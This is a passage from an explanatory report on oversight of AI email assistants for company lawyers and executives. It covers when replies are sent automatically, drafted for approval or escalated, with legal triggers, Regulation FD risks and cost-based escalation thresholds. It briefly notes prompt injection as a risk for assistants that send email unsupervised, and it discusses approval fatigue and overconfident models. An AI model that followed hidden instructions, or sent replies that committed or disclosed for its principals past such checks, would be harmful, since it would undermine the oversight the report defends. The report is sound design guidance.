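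The company could argue that the seller's request extended the right as well, but a lawyer would have avoided the argument by replying, "5 December is fine, provided our right to cancel runs until 8 December." The email contains no legal vocabulary, so a filter for words like "waive" or "deadline" would miss it. An assistant could spot the problem only if it had read the purchase contract and connected the two dates. A simpler rule is to let the assistant schedule only meetings that no contract depends on, such as introductory calls.

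Acknowledging a formal notice is a harder mistake to avoid, because a simple acknowledgment is usually the assistant's safest reply. For example, a customer emails a letter ending a contract on 60 days' notice and asks the company to confirm receipt, but the contract requires notice to arrive by courier. If the assistant replies, "Thank you, your message has reached us", the customer has written evidence of when the notice arrived, and the company may also have weakened its argument that an email didn't count. A lawyer might still confirm receipt, but would probably add that the company reserves its rights.

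Anthropic's instructions treat subpoenas (formal demands for evidence) in a similar way. Acknowledging receipt is one of the listed types of reply, but a lawyer must always review it. So for ordinary mail, an assistant has to read attachments before acknowledging them. If it can't open one, it should pass the message on.

An out-of-office note can reveal confidential information almost regardless of which email it answers. Suppose an assistant writes the chief executive's note from the calendar: "I'm in Rotterdam until Thursday, meeting the board of Van Dijk Packaging. For anything urgent, please contact our mergers counsel." The note is accurate and helpful, but every journalist, competitor and employee who writes that week can infer from it that a takeover is possible. Removing the company's name isn't enough, because "mergers counsel" reveals almost as much. A safe note would be "I'm away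 until Thursday; please contact my office," which the assistant can write without the calendar entry's title.

### One system that sends some replies itself

SwiftCase, a British system for businesses that handle many similar cases, such as insurance claims, can send some replies without approval. Its founder, Sykes (2026), explains in *The email the AI answers on its own* that the software first sorts an incoming email into a category and looks up the case file. It then decides what to do and reads any attachments, once to identify each document and again to extract its contents. It can draft or send a reply, update the case, open a new one, escalate, or do nothing.

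The software scores its work from 0 to 1. At 0.85 or above, it sends the reply and records it on the case's timeline. Between 0.70 and 0.85, it gives the draft to a member of staff for review, with a list of possible problems, such as an ambiguous policy number. Below 0.70, it creates a task for someone to decide what to send.

Four kinds of email go to a person regardless of the score: complaints or escalations, messages with a negative tone, critically urgent messages, and any category the firm has marked for human review. Sykes gives a good reason for including complaints. When a regulated British financial firm receives one, legal duties and time limits begin. If an assistant automatically answered it as an ordinary question, the firm would lose some of that time.

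The score combines eleven weighted measures. Most concern how well the software understood the email and whether the draft answers it. An approved template, the sender's history, and the frequency of contact count for 5% each. (The published weights add up to 110%, so the software presumably rescales them.) A reply to a stranger with no approved template could still reach 0.85 if it scored perfectly on everything else. The weakness of using a score instead of separate tests is that a clear email can make up for an unknown recipient.

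None of the eleven measures covers whether the reply commits the firm or reveals a secret. The packaging seller's email would probably score well, since it is short, polite and unambiguous, and comes from a regular contact. A firm using this design would have to mark these kinds of email for human review itself. Sykes says the weights reflect the company's assumptions and advises firms to gather evidence from their own email before relying on the score.

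### Draft-only or limited sending?

The Alabama State Bar makes the strongest official case for limiting assistants to drafts. It recommends a documented human review before an agent takes any action on a client matter, and its checklist includes whether the lawyer reviewed AI-written client messages before they went out. Clio also wants a lawyer to sign off on client emails. Mixus, which makes email-based agents, goes further and builds the requirement into its software, using what Stanford CodeX calls "deterministic gates" to hold work until a person approves it.

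The argument for requiring approval is that a sent email can't be taken back and a person might notice what the software missed. A general counsel who remembers the cancellation date will stop the email about the packaging machine, even if no rule would have caught it. But Alabama also tells lawyers to write down which tasks an agent may perform autonomously, which would be unnecessary if agents could never act autonomously. The two recommendations are consistent if the autonomous tasks lie outside client matters, such as arranging the photocopier repair.

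Supporters of letting assistants send some emails on their own argue that waiting for approval can also cause problems. A customer may keep a delivery driver at the gate until the insurance certificate arrives, while the only person who can approve the email is on a flight. IMDA lists communications among the actions that may need approval, but considers continuous human oversight of every agent's work impractical at scale. Sykes, who sells software that sends routine replies, thinks they can go out without approval.

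They also argue that constant approvals wear out people's attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding tool approve 97% of permission requests. If 40 of a general counsel's 100 daily drafts are thank-yous and meeting times, having to approve those too can get her into the habit of clicking "send".

Anthropic has acted on this argument beyond coding. In October 2026 it announced that an automated check would replace individual approvals by default in new sessions of most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. The announcement does not explain how the check treats outgoing email, so a firm that relies on Claude to ask before sending should test whether it still does.

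The software developer Simon Willison agrees that constantly asking people for confirmation doesn't make them safe, but he worries more about prompt injection. That risk is a serious objection to letting an assistant send email without approval, though fixed wording and a short list of recipients limit what a hidden instruction could make it do.

For client matters, the better rule is to let the assistant draft replies but not send them, because the official guidance favours this and mistakes can have serious consequences. The case for letting it send some replies itself is stronger for a company's everyday email, provided that those replies use fixed wording and pass all six tests. A general counsel adds almost nothing by approving "Tuesday at 10 works", and could better spend the time on the machine contract.

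Firms can also loosen control in stages. Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* reports that Garfield AI's founder was watching all the documents the system produced at launch and would move to "risk-based sampling" once he was confident in them, though the client would still approve each step. Sykes suggests starting with the kinds of email whose drafts staff already send unchanged. This is sensible only if staff have been reading the drafts, and IMDA warns that a low rate of changes can be a sign of rubber-stamping. Before a firm lets the assistant send any category of email without approval, someone who did not approve the original drafts should check a sample of them against the case files.

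## Which emails must go to a lawyer or a senior executive?

An assistant should pass an email to a lawyer or senior executive when a reply could change somebody's legal position. The most explicit published list of such emails is in Anthropic's open-source legal plugin for Claude, which contains the *legal-response* instructions. The list covers lawsuits, regulators and waivers well, but it has no trigger for inside information, and one of its triggers would apply to nearly every message in a chief executive's mailbox.

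Anthropic released the plugin on 2 February 2026 and keeps it on GitHub, a code-sharing site, in the knowledge-work-plugins repository. Kozaris, Campbell and Kumaragamage tested it for the law firm Allens in *AI and the legal profession*. They found that it was well made for an early-stage product but lacked the safeguards of tools built only for lawyers. The plugin's default contract positions reflect American law, according to Anthropic's *Legal Productivity Plugin*, so companies elsewhere have to adapt them.

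Anthropic also designed the list for drafts that a user reviews before sending. If an assistant sends replies by itself, nobody can catch a trigger it has missed.

### The eight universal triggers

Under Anthropic's instructions, the assistant must not produce a standard reply to any kind of enquiry if one of these applies:

- The matter could lead to a lawsuit or a regulatory investigation.
- The enquiry comes from a regulator, another government agency or the police.
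- The reply could create a binding commitment or waive a right.
- Somebody could face criminal liability.
- The press is involved or is likely to be.
- The team has never handled anything like it.
- The laws of several places apply and conflict.
- The matter involves executive leadership or board members.

The threat of a lawsuit matters partly because it can create a duty to keep documents. Under American federal law, the duty begins once a company reasonably anticipates litigation, even if nobody has filed a claim. Perkins Coie's *Reasonable Anticipation of Litigation Under FRCP 37(e)* explains this test and gives the same one for government investigations. A customer who writes, "We have been patient about the March deliveries, but we are now considering our options," may have triggered the duty without using a legal term.

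This trigger therefore has to stop the assistant from deleting as well as replying, even before the company issues a legal hold. The company owes the court a duty to preserve evidence, as *Amended Rule 37(e)* points out, so the customer doesn't have to ask the company to keep anything.

The law leaves some room for accidental loss. Exterro's *Court Finds Duty to Preserve Triggered at Termination, Not Earlier* describes *Li v. Merck*, a 2025 employment case in which a federal court in California held that the duty to preserve evidence began when the employee's job ended. The court also required proof that the company had lost evidence before it would impose sanctions. According to the committee note to the federal rule on lost electronic information, which e-Discovery Team reproduces, a loss is often harmless if a copy exists elsewhere. The harshest penalties require an intent to deprive the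 other side of the evidence. An assistant's routine clean-up would seldom meet that test, but an owner who left it running after a clear threat of litigation would have to explain why.

A waiver is the loss of a right through what someone says or does. Under American sales law, for example, a buyer that repeatedly accepts late deliveries without objecting can lose the right to insist on the agreed dates until it gives fair notice. A single reply of "no problem, thanks for letting us know" may do little damage, but an assistant that sends one every time a shipment is late could help the supplier show a pattern of acceptance.

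Replies to a regulator are statements to the government. In the United States, knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency can be a crime even without an oath. A mistake by software would lack the necessary intent, but the company would still have to correct it with an agency that was already asking questions. If criminal liability is possible, the company and its employees may also need different lawyers. If a manager's AI assistant replies, "Happy to explain how I approved the payments," the reply helps investigators and may harm the manager.

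Conflicting laws can make every quick answer wrong. For example, a German customer might ask the company to delete personal data that an American lawsuit requires it to keep. The trigger for unfamiliar matters is meant for problems that nobody thought to list. To tell which matters are unfamiliar, the assistant needs some record of what the team has handled before.

### Extra triggers for particular kinds of mail

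Anthropic adds narrower triggers for certain common enquiries.

| Kind of email | Escalate when |
|---|---|
| Request about personal data | It concerns a child, or health, biometric or genetic data; a legal hold covers the data; an employee or former employee has a dispute with the company; the request is unusually broad; local law has unusual requirements; a regulator sent it |
| Legal hold | Criminal liability is possible; the scope is unclear, disputed or too broad; an earlier hold covers a related matter; the hold would seriously disrupt the business or conflicts with a duty to delete; a recipient objects |
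| Vendor's legal question | There is a dispute or possible breach; the vendor threatens to sue or leave; the question concerns regulation; the answer could commit the company or affect a negotiation |
| Confidentiality agreement | The other party is a competitor; the agreement covers classified information; a merger seems likely; the subject is unusual, such as AI training data |
| Subpoena | Always |

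Whether an email must go to a lawyer or a senior executive sometimes depends on facts outside the email. A former employee's request for "all the data you hold about me" looks the same whether or not that person is preparing a claim for unfair dismissal, so the assistant would need access to a list of current disputes. A vendor that asks when its contract ends may only want to update its records. But if the two companies are negotiating a renewal, a reply that adds "we haven't looked at other suppliers yet" weakens the buyer's position.

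Subpoenas need a lawyer because a company that hands over too much can waive privilege, while one that hands over too little can be held in contempt, according to Anthropic's *subpoena-triage*. The deadline for objecting may also fall before the documents are due. Practical Law's *Subpoenas*, a checklist for company lawyers, includes confirming that the sender served the subpoena properly and putting a legal hold in place. A grand jury subpoena is part of a criminal investigation and should go straight to a criminal lawyer.

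One passage in Anthropic's instructions requires a lawyer's review "always", and another requires it "almost always". "Always" is the better rule for a mailbox assistant because software is ill-suited to finding the exceptions.

A demand letter, which asks for money or action and usually threatens a lawsuit, is less clear. Anthropic's *demand-received* treats most of them as manageable with a structured response or a holding letter, and expects only a small fraction to need escalation within the legal department. But those instructions assume that a lawyer is already choosing the response, and each choice has a legal cost:

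- A full reply commits the company to a position in writing.
- A holding letter may gain two to four weeks but settles nothing.
- A settlement offer gets legal protection from its substance and context, so typing "settlement communication" at the top isn't enough.
- Silence can count against the company in some cases, for example when it never disputes a bill.

An assistant should forward every demand letter in an unsupervised mailbox to a lawyer the day it arrives, because doing nothing is also a choice.

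### In-house counsel, outside counsel or an executive?

Anthropic's *Legal Risk Assessment Skill* has a separate list of matters for outside counsel, in three levels.

| Outside counsel | Matters |
|---|---|
| Mandatory | Active lawsuits; government inquiries; possible criminal liability; anything that could affect securities disclosures; anything that needs board notification or approval |
| Strongly recommended | New or unsettled legal questions; unfamiliar or conflicting jurisdictions; financial exposure above the company's limits; specialist fields such as antitrust; major regulatory changes; significant mergers |
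| Worth considering | Complex contract disputes; employment claims, including whistleblower protection; possible data breaches; intellectual property disputes; disagreements with insurers |

"Mandatory" is Anthropic's recommendation, and the law generally requires less. Few companies would hire an outside firm for a $2,000 small claim or for the board's approval of a new bank signatory. The document is also inconsistent about regulators. Its list makes outside counsel mandatory for any regulatory inquiry, but its risk-scoring scheme gives a regulatory inquiry as an example of a high risk, for which the company should only consider outside help.

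A mailbox assistant can send all these matters to the general counsel without resolving this itself. The general counsel knows which firms the company uses and whether any of them has a conflict of interest. A company without its own lawyers needs the list more, because its legal emails can only go to an outside firm.

Some escalated emails don't need a lawyer. Anthropic's later instructions for contract approvals, *escalation-flagger*, separate legal issues from business decisions, which should go to the person who runs that part of the business. They also require each escalation to name a specific person or role, because "legal leadership" is too vague. In the sample scheme, a paralegal can approve standard terms below $50,000 and a company lawyer can approve some non-standard terms below $500,000. The general counsel handles the rest and can refer it to the finance director or the board.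 The eight universal triggers specify only which emails to stop, so a company has to name a recipient for each.

### What an executive's mailbox adds

Executives receive some kinds of email that seldom reach a legal department. For example, an investor may ask about next quarter's profits in what looks like small talk, and answering can break securities law.

In the United States, Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure") prohibits a public company, or anyone acting for it, from giving important unpublished information only to certain securities professionals and shareholders who might trade on it (O'Melveny, *SEC Charges DraftKings with Regulation FD Violations for Disclosing Material Nonpublic Information*, 2024). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces the rule.

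An email assistant could do something similar to what led to a 2024 case against DraftKings, a betting company. According to NYU Law, posts appeared in July 2023 on the chief executive's personal X and LinkedIn accounts, which a public relations firm operated. The posts described "really strong growth" in states where DraftKings already operated, according to Covington's *Nonpublic Information Disclosed on CEO’s Social Media Accounts* (2024). DraftKings had not yet published its results for the quarter. Its policies against such posts did not prevent them.

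The firm quickly deleted the posts at DraftKings' request, but Regulation FD still required the company to tell everyone else promptly, and DraftKings waited seven days. It paid a $200,000 penalty, as BCLP's *Social media posts result in SEC fines for Regulation FD violations* (2024) reports. After an accidental disclosure, "promptly" generally means within 24 hours of a senior official learning of it, or by the start of the next trading day if that is later. So if an assistant emails a sales figure to one investor, someone must tell a securities lawyer within hours, because recalling the message won't fix the disclosure.

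An executive probably couldn't blame an AI assistant for a selective disclosure. Free Writings (2023) explains that a senior official who tells an employee to make such a disclosure is responsible for it. Telling an assistant to "keep our investors happy" is a vaguer instruction, but it would be risky for an executive to rely on that difference.

Even a one-word reply can be a disclosure. Suppose a fund manager asks in the last week of the quarter, "Are you still comfortable with the forecast?" In the *Excerpt From May 2001 Interim Supplement to Publicly Available Telephone Interpretations* (2001), SEC staff accept that a company may sometimes confirm a public forecast privately, depending on whether the confirmation adds important information. One factor is the time since the forecast. Unlike a "yes" the day after the forecast, a "yes" in the last week suggests how the quarter actually went.

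This trigger is fairly easy to build because the rule covers only certain recipients. It does not cover ordinary business messages to customers and suppliers, or messages to the press and government agencies, according to *FAQs Regulation FD*. An American company can therefore have the assistant hold every reply to an analyst, broker, fund manager or shareholder. British and EU market-abuse rules restrict improper disclosure of inside information to anyone, including a supplier, so companies there also need a trigger based on content.

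Press enquiries need their own escalation rule even where Regulation FD doesn't apply. A reporter can print the assistant's reply as the company's position, and a false statement that moves the share price can lead to a fraud claim. A refusal can also reveal information, since a reporter who reads "We can't comment on the closure yet" learns that there is a closure.

Board emails that look trivial can have immediate legal effect. Under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, directors can act without a meeting if they all consent in writing or electronically. A company secretary may email a resolution and ask each director to reply "Approved". If an assistant sends that reply, it may appear to have cast the director's vote, which directors can't normally delegate. Only the director should answer, and questions about an unclear resolution should go to the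 general counsel.

Whistleblower complaints are harder to recognise, because employees often describe what they saw without calling it a complaint. American listed companies must have a procedure for complaints about accounting, supervised by the board's audit committee. SEC rules also forbid impeding anyone from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency. A reply that asks the employee to "keep this between us for now" could break that rule, though it sounds like ordinary discretion.

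EU law requires companies with at least 50 workers to acknowledge a whistleblower's report within seven days, so the assistant can't simply ignore one. It should send the report at once to whoever runs the official reporting channel, and never copy in the department it concerns.

FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers, also requires firms to supervise their correspondence, which includes any message sent to 25 or fewer retail investors within 30 days. A message to more than 25 in that period generally needs a qualified supervisor's approval before it is sent. An assistant could exceed the limit unnoticed by sending the same paragraph about a fund to 26 clients who each asked about it, so it would need to count its replies and stop before the 26th.

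Firms must also capture and answer customers' written complaints and keep business emails, normally for three years. The SEC is considering changing its record-keeping requirements for brokers, according to Law360's *SEC's 2026 Agenda Eyes Exec Comp, Recordkeeping Reforms*. Until it changes them, a broker's AI assistant should not be able to delete email.

### Ten emails to a chief executive

Suppose the manufacturer's shares trade in New York, and its chief executive finds these ten emails on a Monday morning.

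| Email | Where it goes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A trade association that the company belongs to offers two times for an introductory call | Answer | The address is known, and no contract depends on the call |
| A fund manager asks, "Still comfortable with the full-year forecast?" | Lawyer | A private "yes" may be selective disclosure |
| A supplier offers 3% off if the company doubles its order | Executive | Price and volume are business decisions |
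| An existing customer asks for the current insurance certificate | Answer | It is a standard document that the insurer has already issued |
| A warehouse manager writes, "Finance asked us to date the Denver shipment September, but it left in October" | Lawyer | The company may have recorded revenue in the wrong quarter |
| The company secretary asks directors to reply "Approved" to a resolution | Executive | The reply may be a vote, so the chief executive must decide personally |
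| A university asks the chief executive to give a talk in May | Draft | Accepting commits a day of the chief executive's time |
| A reporter asks whether the Ohio plant is closing | Executive | The company must decide whether to comment at all |
| A former distributor writes, "After eleven years, we are disappointed and considering our options" | Lawyer | A lawsuit is possible, and the company may have to keep documents |
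| A law firm sends "a request for records" in a case between two other companies | Lawyer | The attachment is a subpoena |

The warehouse manager's email should go to the general counsel, who can take it to the audit committee. It is the easiest to mishandle. A sorting system might file it under logistics because it mentions a shipment and two months. A slightly better system would detect that it concerns accounts and forward it to the finance director, who may have given the instruction.

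The reporter's question may need both an executive and a lawyer. The executive decides whether the company will comment, but the lawyer should check the wording, because an unannounced closure could be inside information and American law often requires advance notice of large layoffs. The supplier's offer needs a lawyer only if the larger order would change the contract's other terms.

### Narrowing the executive trigger

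Anthropic's last universal trigger applies when a matter "involves executive leadership or board members". All ten emails do, because the chief executive receives them. Taken literally, the trigger would stop the insurance certificate as well as the subpoena, and the chief executive would probably turn it off the same day.

The wording makes more sense in a legal department, where most enquiries come from vendors, customers and sales staff, and one about a director is unusual. In an executive's own mailbox, the trigger should depend on what the message is about, whoever sent or received it. A workable version would be:

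*Escalate if the message concerns an executive's or director's conduct, pay, shares, health, appointment or departure, or asks a director to vote, consent or sign.*

This version stops the board resolution, and also the warehouse manager's email if the assistant treats "Finance" as a possible reference to the finance director. It therefore stops two emails at most, down from ten. It would also catch a recruiter's email about candidates to replace the finance director, which none of the other seven triggers clearly covers.

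Narrowing the executive trigger also lets the assistant answer some emails it should pass on, such as the fund manager's question. That question is entirely familiar, contains no threat of a lawsuit, doesn't come from a regulator or journalist, and creates no contract. Only the overbroad executive trigger would have sent it to a professional, and only by accident. A listed company that narrows this trigger should add the one for investors and analysts on the same day.

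Other triggers need smaller changes. A rule that escalates every email from a government address will catch newsletters and automatic tax receipts, so it should apply only when the agency asks for something, alleges something or sets a deadline. Anthropic advises making triggers specific, and the instructions in *escalation-flagger* exclude clearly acceptable terms from escalation. If the assistant is unsure, it should escalate and explain why. The twelve legal plugins Anthropic released in May begin with an interview about the team's escalation chain, which is a good time to settle the wording of these triggers.

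The interview should also cover complaints about the mailbox's owner. A chief executive should decide how to handle most escalated mail in their own inbox, but an email that accuses them of something also needs to reach the general counsel or the chair of the audit committee. The chief executive will still see the email, but shouldn't be able to turn off this forwarding in the assistant's settings.

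## How is the threshold for escalation set?

A company sets an escalation threshold by comparing the cost of having a person check a reply with the harm a wrong reply would do. Fixed triggers handle subpoenas and reporters' questions, so the threshold matters only for other mail. Researchers had worked out most of the arithmetic by 1999, but realistic figures to put into it are harder to find.

### "Tell me" and "do it"

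*A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings* (Kozierok and Maes, 1992) describes a program at the MIT Media Lab that recorded how its user answered meeting invitations, which arrived as structured emails. For each new invitation, the program looked up the five most similar past ones and predicted what the user would do. Its confidence was higher when the past invitations closely matched the new one and the user had done the same thing each time.

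*Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) describes a meeting-scheduling agent whose user could set two confidence thresholds. Above the "tell-me" threshold, the agent showed its prediction. Above the "do-it" threshold, which would usually be higher, it could answer without checking with the user, provided that the meeting was far enough away. The paper also uses these thresholds for email. Each kind of action had its own pair, so a user could demand more confidence for actions that were harder to reverse, such as deleting a message instead of filing it.

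Maes's 1994 email agent, Maxims, worked with the same two thresholds. According to MIT News' *Software agents can smooth users' interactions with computers*, it ranked messages by sender, decided which to archive, forward or delete, and showed its recommendation in an extra column. It could lose a message or forward it to the wrong person, but it couldn't concede a legal claim because it didn't write replies.

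The confidence score in these agents measured similarity to past cases. A score of 0.8 did not mean the agent was right 80% of the time, so users had to choose their thresholds by eye. Maes and Kozierok suggested showing them a plot of the agent's right and wrong predictions at each level of confidence. In tests with simulated users, seven scheduling agents eventually made most of their correct predictions with high confidence and almost all of their wrong ones with low confidence, which made a threshold easy to choose. The researchers expected this separation to take longer with real people, who are less consistent. SwiftCase's cut-off of 0.85 has the same limitation today, because its weighted score is not a probability either.

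### Act, ask or do nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft system that ran on top of Outlook. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Based on that estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

LookOut chose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. Suppose the outcomes have these values, on a scale from 0 to 1:

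| Option | User wants an appointment | User doesn't want one |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.7 | 1.0 |

If LookOut could only act or do nothing, acting would gain 0.3 when the user wanted an appointment and lose 0.9 when the user did not. The loss is three times the gain, so acting makes sense only if the chance that the user wants an appointment is above 75%. In general, the threshold is the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain.

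If LookOut can also ask the user what to do, it needs two thresholds. With these values, it should do nothing below 50%, ask between 50% and 87.5%, and act above that. The option to ask raises the threshold for acting from 75% to 87.5%, because answering a question takes the user little effort and avoids most of the damage from a wrong guess. A company whose lawyers can quickly answer an assistant's questions should therefore let the assistant do less on its own.

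Horvitz also showed how the threshold for acting changes with circumstances. It rises when the user is concentrating on something else, because an unwanted interruption does more harm, and falls when the user is in a hurry, because doing nothing does more harm. Lowering the threshold for hurried users was reasonable for LookOut, whose mistakes put an unwanted calendar on the screen. It could be dangerous in an executive's mailbox, because an executive in a hurry is also less likely to notice that the assistant has sent something wrong.

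### The formula

LookOut had to predict what its user wanted. An assistant that writes to outsiders also has to get the answer right, and *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) gives a simpler rule for that case. The rule uses a review cost, which is the time a person spends on an escalated email, and an error cost, which the company bears if the assistant sends a wrong reply. A correct reply has no cost.

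Call the probability that the reply is right *p*. Sending it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × error cost. The assistant should escalate when the review is cheaper than that, which gives:

*Escalate if p < 1 − (review cost ÷ error cost).*

According to the paper's first theorem, this is the only threshold that minimises the expected cost if the assistant's confidence is perfectly calibrated. If the threshold is lower, the assistant sends some replies that were worth checking, and if it is higher, people check some that aren't worth checking.

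Suppose a review costs $30, for six minutes of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour. The last column of this table shows how many replies in a row the assistant would have to get right before the company could be 95% confident that the assistant meets the threshold.

| Mistake | Error cost | Threshold | Replies without an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misbooked meeting | $120 | 0.75 | 11 |
| An out-of-date price sent to a customer | $3,000 | 0.99 | 299 |
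| An unauthorised concession | $300,000 | 0.9999 | About 30,000 |

If reviewing a reply is more trouble than a mistake in it would be, as with a clumsy thank-you note, the threshold falls below zero and nobody should check the reply.

### Why grave matters need triggers instead

The figure of 30,000 is roughly how many replies without an error it takes before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. If the assistant made an unauthorised concession in one of every 10,000 replies, the chance of seeing none in *n* replies would be 0.9999ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 30,000 replies. If one error occurs, the number needed rises to about 47,000.

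No company is likely to collect this evidence. If the manufacturer gets ten emails a week that invite a concession, it would need 58 years, and it would have to restart the count whenever the provider updated the model. Someone would also have to check every reply carefully enough to notice a concession. A company therefore has no practical way to check whether an assistant's reported confidence of 99.99% is accurate.

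A fixed trigger avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on the assistant's confidence. It also costs little. Reviewing ten emails a week at $30 each costs $15,600 a year, so the trigger pays for itself if it prevents one $300,000 concession every 19 years.

But the assistant still has to recognise which emails invite a concession, and it can get that wrong too. The seller of the packaging machine asked only to move a test by a week. Suppose the assistant's acceptance has a 10% chance of naming the wrong day, which would cost $120, and a 0.1% chance of giving up a right worth $300,000. The assistant is about 90% likely to be right, which is above the 0.75 threshold for meetings, so it sends the reply. Yet the expected cost of sending it is $312, made up of $12 for the wrong day and $300 for the lost right, which is more than ten times the cost of a review.

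The formula assumes that all errors are equally harmful, but some mistakes in an email do more harm than others. A company should therefore base each category's threshold on the worst mistake that could plausibly occur in it. This is another reason to keep contract-related meetings out of the scheduling category. It is also a reason to prefer triggers that depend on something easy to check, such as the sender's address or an open dispute with the same company, over triggers that depend on the model's interpretation of the email.

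### What overconfidence costs

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's second theorem covers an assistant whose confidence is consistently too high or too low. The bias shifts the threshold the assistant actually applies by the same amount, and the expected loss grows with the bias in either direction.

If the assistant overestimates its chance of being right by five points, it will send a meeting reply when it estimates that chance at 75% but the true figure is 70%. The expected cost of that reply is 30% of $120, or $36, which is $6 more than the $30 a review would have cost. The extra cost falls to almost nothing as the true chance approaches 75%. If the replies are spread evenly between 70% and 75%, the extra cost averages $3 per reply, or $3,000 for a thousand of them.

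Most replies fall outside that narrow range, and the bias makes no difference to them. If one reply in twenty falls inside it, the loss averages 15 cents per reply across all mail. An assistant that is five points too cautious would waste about the same amount on unnecessary reviews. The loss grows faster than the error, because a ten-point error doubles both the width of the range and the average loss within it, making the total four times as high.

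The same five-point error is very expensive for concessions. If an assistant puts its chance of being right at 99.99% when the true chance is 94.99%, it will send a reply with an expected cost of $15,030 to avoid a $30 review.

Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, proves a related limit for a small AI model that hands difficult work to a larger one. At the threshold where acting and escalating cost the same, the average excess cost is at most the error cost multiplied by the average gap between the model's estimated and true chances of success. For the five-point bias, the limit is $6 per meeting reply and $15,000 per concession. Shaikh concludes that developers should improve a model's calibration before they adjust its threshold, because no threshold can catch a confidently wrong reply. This is a serious problem in practice because most of the models DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju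 tested overestimated their own accuracy.

### Anthropic's risk matrix

Legal departments more often use a grid. Under the risk assessment instructions in Anthropic's legal plugin, a risk's score is its severity (1 to 5) multiplied by its likelihood (1 to 5).

| Score | Colour | What the legal team should do |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Green | Accept the risk and record it; no escalation |
| 5–9 | Yellow | Name an owner, reduce the risk and monitor it |
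| 10–15 | Orange | Escalate to senior counsel |
| 16–25 | Red | Alert the general counsel, top executives or the board, and hire outside counsel |

A critical risk with a remote chance of happening (5 × 1) gets the same score of 5 as a negligible risk that is almost certain (1 × 5). Both are yellow, so neither reaches senior counsel, even though "critical" includes the loss of more than a quarter of a contract's value and possible personal liability for directors, while "negligible" means a minor inconvenience.

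The result is worse for the next square, a remote risk of "high" severity, which can mean losing up to a quarter of the contract's value. This risk scores 4, so it is green, needs no escalation and ranks below the near-certain inconvenience.

The multiplication fails because the levels are not equal steps. A loss of less than 1% of the contract's value counts as severity 2, 1–5% as severity 3, 5–25% as severity 4, and anything above that as severity 5. A critical loss (severity 5) is therefore at least 25 times as large as a low one (severity 2), but its severity number is only 2.5 times as high. Suppose that, on a $10 million contract, the critical risk is a one-in-1,000 chance of a $4 million loss and the negligible one is a 95% chance of a $20 courier charge. The two risks get the same score, although their expected costs are $4,000 and $19.

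Measuring losses as a share of the contract is also a problem, because it can rate a small loss as more serious than a much larger one. On the financial test, losing $600 on a $2,000 contract is critical, while losing $1.5 million on a $50 million contract is only moderate.

The matrix has the advantage that lawyers can use it without inventing a probability, and Anthropic presents it as a starting point for companies to adapt to their own appetite for risk. The plugin's separate list for outside counsel also applies regardless of the score, so a matter with a remote chance of criminal liability still goes to a lawyer, though one with a remote chance of a large commercial loss may not.

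A simple fix is to send every risk of severity 4 or 5 to senior counsel, however unlikely it is. The matrix still can't replace the threshold for email, because it measures how risky a matter is, not how likely a particular reply is to be wrong. For example, a lawsuit that scores 20 can produce an email about where to park. The matrix is more useful for estimating the error cost in the formula.

### Delay and deadlines

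The formula's review cost should include the harm done while the sender waits. Shaikh counts added delay as part of the cost of escalating, and the same applies to human review. If a delivery driver waits at the gate for an insurance certificate and the delay costs $45, escalation costs $75 instead of $30. With an error cost of $120, the threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.375, so the assistant should send the certificate even when it is somewhat more likely to be wrong than right.

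The arithmetic is correct, but that outcome is undesirable. A low threshold of this kind usually means the company needs a faster reviewer, such as an office manager who can open the certificate and check the date in a minute.

A deadline can also make a mistake more harmful. Kozierok and Maes let their agent act unchecked only when a meeting was far enough away, which makes sense because a mistake about a distant meeting is easier to correct. Urgency therefore gives reasons both to raise and to lower the threshold, because it makes both waiting and being wrong more harmful. Horvitz's example of the rushed user covers only the harm of waiting.

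Legal deadlines are the hardest case, because failing to reply can cost as much as replying badly. Suppose a right worth $300,000 expires at midnight, and there is a 5% chance that the general counsel won't see the escalated email in time. Escalation now has an expected cost of $15,030, and under the formula, the assistant could answer alone if it were 95% confident. If the email also goes to a second lawyer who independently has a 5% chance of missing it, the chance that both miss it is 0.25%. The expected cost of escalating falls to about $780, or a little more if both lawyers spend time on it, and the threshold returns to about 99.7%. It is better to put effort into reaching a lawyer than to lower the threshold because one might miss the email.

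### When reviewers are busy or wrong

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju assume that both costs are known and fixed, but acknowledge that in practice neither may be. The review cost in particular depends on how much else the reviewer has to do.

Suppose the general counsel has time for 20 reviews a day and the thresholds produce 35. She should take the 20 with the highest expected cost of error, which may not be the 20 in which the assistant has least confidence. A meeting reply with a 70% chance of being right has an expected cost of $36, while a price quotation with a 98% chance of being right and an error cost of $10,000 has an expected cost of $200, so the quotation should come first. The remaining 15 reviews can wait until the next day if the delay does little harm.

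If this happens every day, $30 is too low a figure for a review, because checking a meeting time keeps the general counsel from catching mistakes in other emails. The company can let the assistant send more low-risk replies without review, or it can have someone less busy review them. It shouldn't relax the fixed triggers to clear the queue, because the emails they catch are the reason for having a reviewer.

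Reviewers also make mistakes, so Shaikh's version of the formula replaces the 1 with the probability that the reviewer is right. If a tired lawyer gets 95% of meeting replies right, the threshold for a misbooked meeting falls from 0.75 to 0.70, because escalation now prevents fewer errors. Shaikh assumes that this probability is the same for every task. That is optimistic for email, since the messages that confuse an assistant often confuse people too.

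This adjustment shouldn't apply to unauthorised concessions, because an assistant doesn't gain the authority to make them by being right more often than a general counsel. If a general counsel with authority to waive the late-delivery charge does so unwisely, the waiver is still the company's own decision.

### Who sets the numbers

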